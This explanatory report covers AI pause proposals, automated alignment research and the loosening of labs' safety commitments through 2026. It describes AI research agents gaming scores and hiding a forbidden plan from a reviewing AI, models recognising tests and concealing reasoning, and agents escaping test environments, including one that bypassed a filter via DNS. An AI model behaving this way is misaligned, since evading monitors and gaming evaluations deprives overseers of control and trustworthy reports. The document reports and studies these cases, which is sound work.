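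The author suggests that such cases are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. The rules on recombinant DNA, for example, remained stricter after the 1974 moratorium than they had been before it. Investors and skilled workers also move to other fields, which is the outcome wolajacy fears. The author concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

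These precedents are only weak evidence, because hardly any money depended on driving a car faster, while AI companies would have enormous incentives to catch up. The AI boom began with a kind of overhang. Second Thoughts notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. No pause had created this stock, but developers quickly used it.

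AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a developer that resumes after a pause catches up to where it would have been or continues at its old rate. Suppose a company is three years from some dangerous capability and pauses for one year. If it catches up fully, it still reaches the capability in three years, but makes all the progress in the last two. The pause gains no time, but the company doesn't lose its lead. If it resumes at its old rate, it takes four years and loses a year to any rival that kept going. The actual outcome is probably somewhere in between. A critic who warns that a pause would both cause a dangerous jump in capabilities and hand the lead to China therefore has to accept that the bigger the jump, the less of the lead is lost.

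In Gan's model, a jump in capability can lower the risk by shortening the time a company spends with each dangerous system. Governments could also limit the jump by restricting chips during the pause, as the "hardwired pause" would. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that covers only training and ends abruptly.

### AI that does safety research

If models can do safety research, a more capable model could speed up the work that makes it safe. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes the most detailed test of this idea so far. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

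In each of ten experiments, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to remove one fault from a small open model. The faults included deceiving users, flattering them, making unsupported claims, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each copy read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then looked at what the other copies had tried and repeated the process, for up to 48 hours in total. The rules barred training the small model to imitate Claude or any other stronger model.

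The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model behaved honestly in 40 per cent of a benchmark's cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They also tested the results on a benchmark they had hidden from the AI.

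The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved behaviour on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the AI closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary.

The human figures come from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

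Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The AI's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so part of its advantage was luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the AI had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

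In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance helps. They started 30 AI runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that a few hours of an experienced researcher's thought add little once an AI can read published human research and test many ideas. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, since all the runs began with a survey of that research.

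The approach is attractive even if the AI is no better than a good researcher, because it costs so little. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five copies working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

As a side effect, the treatment made the small models worse at following precise instructions in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company might hesitate to make its product that much less useful.

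Chen and colleagues also confirmed that their AI research agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues found the cheating partly by reading the AI's reasoning, and they acknowledge that the AI was not trying hard to hide it. An AI that tried harder could corrupt the research on which its successor's safety depends.

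### Can one generation align the next?

Most of these experiments used a strong model to repair a much weaker one, but developers will need to align models stronger than any they already trust. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had received little of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

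This is encouraging, but the difference in capability was small, and Sonnet was optimising for the same automated test that produced the final score. In that test, one AI writes situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge grades the response. A model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming equally safe in real use. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by rejecting any method that made the model better at recognising tests.

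Other experiments support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that, with little human help, reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). Fist and Khan cite a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open safety problem. The models improved performance by 97 per cent in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 per cent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. All of this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic would benefit if people believed that its models could make AI safe.

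Automated safety research supports the claim that safety work needs strong models, but it is weaker evidence against a pause, because the models that did this work would still be available if nobody trained a better one. Companies doing less capability research would also have more chips and staff to spare. The Institute for Progress similarly proposes that the government encourage companies to move resources to other work, such as new applications of existing models, if the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research cross a set threshold.

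How quickly experiments give feedback may matter more than how capable the AI researcher is. Chen and colleagues' AI could make about 150 scored attempts at a problem because each took only half an hour of training. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, the five copies of the AI could make only one attempt each in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to become a problem. Harder alignment failures may take long, repeated runs to observe, while capability researchers usually get feedback sooner, so safety research could speed up a great deal and still fall behind capability research.

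### Faults that the tests miss

The clearest success from outside Anthropic also shows how hard it is to confirm that a safety method has worked. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against deception before it acted. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model's output also more often included statements that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more or less aware of the test, its behaviour changed, so some of the improvement came from recognising the test.

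A year later, this problem affected the assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

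Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5 per cent, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 99 per cent, they will measure 0.1 per cent and may conclude that the model is safe. Testers could compensate by reading the model's reasoning, but Astra's behaviour suggests that this method is getting weaker as well.

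The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. After its cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It could not identify a single cause, but it found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in successive models, possibly because of better training.

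Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. This is the feedback loop Belrose described, in which researchers find a fault, fix it and keep testing for it. The loop works as long as people survive the first failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would not survive a first failure with superintelligence. If they are right, researchers would have to find the important faults in testing.

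In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The rating is a judgment, not a measurement, but Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. If its safety research had fully kept up with capabilities, the rating should have stayed the same or fallen.

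### Telling safety from capability

A better score on a safety benchmark may have little to do with safety research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and his co-authors, used standard benchmarks to give dozens of models a general capability score and found that more capable models also did better on many safety benchmarks. For example, a popular test of truthfulness asks about common misconceptions, so a model that knows more tends to score higher. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Other problems, including flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks, did not reliably disappear as models became more capable.

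Chen and colleagues' experiments avoid this difficulty by comparing the same model before and after safety training. The model's general abilities mostly stayed the same or declined slightly, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. But Chen and colleagues also found that researchers have to keep choosing new benchmarks, because the old ones get easier as models improve. Test recognition makes the problem Ren described worse, because a model today might do well on a safety test because it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas a capable model in 2024 might have done well because it could answer correctly.

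Some safety methods also make models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, but it also turned systems that only continued text into assistants that millions of people pay for. Belrose concluded that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so halting one would stall the other. If she is right, safety work done in parallel also gives companies new reasons and ways to race.

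AI that automates safety research can also be used for capability research. Chen and colleagues' AI searched for training methods that improved its scores on safety benchmarks, and a company could give it mathematics or programming benchmarks instead. The better AI becomes at this kind of research, the more it can speed up both safety and capability work.

This overlap makes it difficult to write a rule that slows capability research without slowing safety research. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making future models more capable, but it exempted work on alignment, safety and security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety. The objection is fair even if the company acts in good faith, because some projects fit both categories. Outside evaluators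 could examine the doubtful cases, but they would need to understand the research well enough to challenge the company's description of it.

### How much work goes into safety

Available figures suggest that safety gets a small share of the effort in AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety research made up about 2 per cent of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022. In September 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. By that estimate, there were fewer than half as many technical safety researchers as company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing.

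Both figures are out of date and depend on what counts as safety. The share of papers could also overstate the effort spent on safety, because companies have more reason to publish safety research than to reveal how they make their models more capable. Neither figure covers compute, and outsiders can't see how a company divides it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gives no number. Gan's figure of 5 per cent of compute is only an assumption.

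A small share could still be enough if AI can do the work cheaply. At $4 an hour, a company could afford thousands of automated researchers, though it would also need chips for their experiments. These researchers would help most with faults that a benchmark can measure. Somebody would still have to discover the faults that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' system had no way to look for them.

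### A year or two, or many years

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two and use it for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. In his second essay on pacing, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland already allows for help from AI in his estimate of many years, and he calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous".

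Some of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. A year of work that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent would achieve the large reduction Amodei hopes for, but it would not give Lifland the high confidence he wants before anyone builds a superintelligence. They also seem to expect different kinds of problems. If the remaining problems resemble the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study, where solutions get a clear score after half an hour, AI could test an enormous number of solutions in a year. If the main problem is finding hidden goals in a model that recognises tests, more attempts may not help, because nobody knows how to score them. Researchers would first have to invent a reliable test, and no one can say whether that will take one year or 20.

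Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide only part of the extra year he wants. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day period Anthropic has adopted would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The estimates are very uncertain, and Amodei also wants other limits on the pace of AI. But he warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If that is right, gaining even the extra year would require a much stronger slowdown than the waiting period, starting almost immediately.

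## What companies did with their safety promises as competition grew

Safety researchers could get more time without any new law if companies voluntarily held their models back. Several companies promised to do so in some circumstances, and dated documents show what each one promised, what it later changed and why it said it did so, and what its rivals had just done. Between 2018 and early 2026, companies weakened most of the promises that could have stopped or delayed a model. In the same period, more of them began to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results.

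### OpenAI: stepping aside, sharing compute and testing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and it never publicly applied the clause. It also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating safety from outside would not be enough.

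OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Three years later, Altman (2026) set out a new list in *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) reported that the promise to step aside was gone. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping one project finish first makes little sense. It is also a convenient view for a company with several strong rivals. One of the new principles, adaptability, explicitly reserves OpenAI's right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out.

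Critics have also noticed that OpenAI's mission statement no longer contains the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal with OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that the mention of safety disappeared in 2024. The removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining sentence is almost exactly the mission in the 2018 charter, which did not contain "safely" either.

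In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent.

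The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two.

Reports of hurried testing began around the same time. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week before its launch in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, while GPT-4's testers had about six months. People involved in the work blamed competition. DeepSeek and Google had both released strong models in the previous three months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the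 newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A few days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for risky models. A new clause allowed it to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a more protective level".

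The clause is reasonable for a single company, because if a dangerous tool is already available to everyone, refusing to offer another one protects hardly anybody. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The check on overall risk may not prevent this, since each further release adds little to the existing danger.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

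Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has made the most detailed case for a safety-minded company building frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need strong models to study, partly because some safety methods work only on large ones. It also argues that if large models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need such models to prove it. Anthropic added that a careful company has to know how to build new safety research into real products quickly.

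Anthropic admitted that this strategy could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. So after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude a few months later, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic avoided starting the chatbot boom, but it delayed the boom by a few months at most.

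One participant in a 2023 discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead, to avoid accelerating the race. The participant also feared that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic was already speeding up progress. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because a spoken impression can't be checked against a text, but it is better evidence that Anthropic did not maintain a strategy of staying just behind the frontier.

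Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, and to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government initiative, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

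That version made little allowance for what rivals did. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

### How the pause pledge went

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. A new footnote, quoted in Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's summary of the most notable changes in that version of the policy does not mention the footnote.

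Anthropic made two further changes in 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, saying this would add unnecessary complexity. On 14 May it narrowed its security standard for the third level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same day, cites a finding that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic defended the narrower standard by arguing that this kind of misuse requires many people to have an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but making the change so soon before the release invites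 suspicion.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the company's general pledge to pause. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. A company executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

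Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

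Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although that is when racing is most dangerous. It kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public but not "hard commitments".

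Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025 and says it was mainly a response to design flaws. Under the old policy, the higher thresholds would probably have required security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model past a threshold could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

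Karnofsky also doubts that it would have helped if Anthropic had paused alone. He thinks a pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit staff, because some companies close behind would have seen an opportunity rather than a warning. He writes that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. That describes the October 2024 version of its policy better than the original, which allowed an exception only in an emergency.

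Some outsiders had never believed in the pledge. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an earlier review on LessWrong, called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the reviewer did not expect one. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding, and worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a company facing a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. A commenter quoted below Karnofsky's post had expected the broken commitments and was more saddened by what he called a "shirking-of-responsibility stance on government regulations".

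On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not have kept. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it weakens the case for relying on a careful company to lead. If the most safety-minded developer would not have paused alone, having it at the frontier protects people only through the safeguards it can add without falling behind.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

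In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including all five discussed here, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Google DeepMind had published its framework a few days before the summit. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it wrote that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic used essentially the same argument a year later and drew much more attention for it. In the same week as the revision, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians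 later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said the first release had been experimental.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and whose risk it could not reduce. "Uniquely" has much the same effect as OpenAI's clause about rivals, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack that another company's model already makes possible.

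xAI published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. There was no strong promise for competition to erode in this case, since xAI did less than its rivals from the start.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, asks independent experts to grade the companies in its AI Safety Index. Their overall grades were:

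| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Several of the graded companies loosened their safety promises during the year, but no company's grade fell. The grades cover much more than those promises, including what companies disclose and how they treat whistleblowers, and the institute changed its criteria between editions. No company scored above D in either 2025 edition on whether it had a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

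### What spread from one company to another

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a race to the top, and it claimed some success when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published a similar framework three months after the original policy, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law. Some companies also adopted classifiers like Anthropic's, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with biological weapons.

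Governments and outside researchers, as well as market pressure, helped frameworks spread. The British government asked companies for such policies before its summit in November 2023, and Meta and xAI published theirs just before the deadline agreed in Seoul. An outside research group, now called METR, helped develop the idea before Anthropic adopted it. The classifiers are better evidence for Amodei's theory, because companies adopted them before any law specifically required them, even though they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy.

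He has also changed his mind about how good practice spreads. He used to think companies would compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do something useful, and other companies to match whatever is visible. The history of the classifiers fits this view. If he is right, there is less reason to hope companies will copy slow, expensive precautions inside their laboratories, where outsiders cannot see them.

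Up to February 2026, the safety practices that spread were ones that companies could adopt without falling months behind. Companies also made exceptions to their promises that depended on what rivals did. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards conditional on rivals' behaviour in February 2025, and OpenAI added an exception that April. A race to the bottom in the wording of promises would look much like this, though the order does not prove that any company copied another.

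### Whether competition was the cause

| Promise | What changed | Reason the company gave | What rivals had just done |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would assist a safer project | Absent from the principles of April 2026 | Not stated directly; Altman wanted nobody to control AGI alone | Several had models of similar strength |
| OpenAI would give a safety team 20% of its compute | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Other groups would take over the work | Anthropic's Claude 3 had beaten GPT-4 on common tests |
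| OpenAI would require set safeguards | Adjustable since April 2025 | A rival's release can change the risk | DeepSeek and Google had released strong models |
| Google DeepMind would apply its framework | Partly conditional on others since February 2025 | Some safeguards need the whole industry | DeepSeek had released R1 |
| Anthropic would pause if safeguards fell behind | General pledge dropped in February 2026 | Collective action and overly rigid rules | Nothing specific; it was preparing for a future problem |

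The last column proves little, because a rival releases a strong model almost every month and any policy change would come soon after one. The stated reasons are not much more reliable. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise can blame its competitors, and a company that is cutting safety work to keep up has good reason to describe the cuts as efficiency.

Companies may also have relaxed their rules because they learned more about the risks. Anthropic decided in 2024 that the early signs of self-replication it had worried about did not justify its stricter safeguards. It also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Learning more should sometimes make rules stricter, and in some respects it did.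 Anthropic added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that could sabotage its developer's work. But its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready mostly weakened, from a firm pledge, to one with a wider exception, to a delay that depends on its rivals.

Some of the early rules were impractical. The research organisation RAND judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", and a few months of harder work would not have changed that. A company could still have obeyed a rule requiring this security by not building the models that needed it. Karnofsky rejected that option largely because rivals would have continued, so the rule was impractical partly because of competition. A pause has also become harder for Anthropic to afford, because the company has made huge agreements for computing power since promising in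 2023 to be financially ready for one.

Leadership changes explain more of what happened at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so the superalignment team might have been in trouble even without competitors. Amodei has run Anthropic throughout, and the company still dropped its pledge. National politics may have affected both companies, since Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation.

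The best public evidence that competition affects safety work is how companies behaved when they were ahead. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 when no rival had released a comparable model, and Anthropic held back the first Claude while it was better than any public chatbot. By 2025, with several competitors close behind, some of OpenAI's testers had only days. This comparison rests on very few cases, and automated testing accounts for some of the difference. It also covers only models that the companies eventually released. Managers who consider a delay and reject it because of competition rarely publish the discussion, so competition may have prevented more safety work than is publicly known.

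## The training pauses and delayed releases of 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their most valuable work after AI agents at both companies got out of their test environments and attacked or probed other organisations' computers. Both companies had several close rivals by then, unlike in the days of GPT-4 and the first Claude, so these pauses are a better test of whether a company can slow down under competition.

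| Company | What stopped | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, project by project | Astra released on 3 September |
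| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Engineers moved to security |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Six to 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |
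| Anthropic | General release of some new models | Until it detects misuse better | Still on hold on 30 November |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service where the agents ran code during training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff used this time to look for weaknesses in the research environments and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

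The next slowdown began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, so the company slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the slowdown began.

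OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later reported that, in the week after the new rules took effect, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

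That is a good result if the aim was to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments. It did much less to slow research as a whole, because the researchers found other uses for the chips. The new monitoring places a more lasting demand on compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored.

### The September pause

During training on 20 September, an OpenAI agent was supposed to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked a direct connection, but the agent got through using DNS, the system that translates web addresses. It tested the connection with a simple question about France, then asked the chatbot for help with its task.

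The summer's work had apparently given OpenAI good alarms but not a fast response. Its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

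On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own systems to search for others. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the hole and resume as quickly as possible.

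OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. The wider pause may have started as late as 25 September, so it lasted between six and 11 days.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. The agent had attempted it even though training already penalised such escapes, so the company planned a new run with more alignment work. This partly answers von Arx, though it does not show that the new run will produce a better-behaved agent.

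OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its condition for resuming. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

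In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

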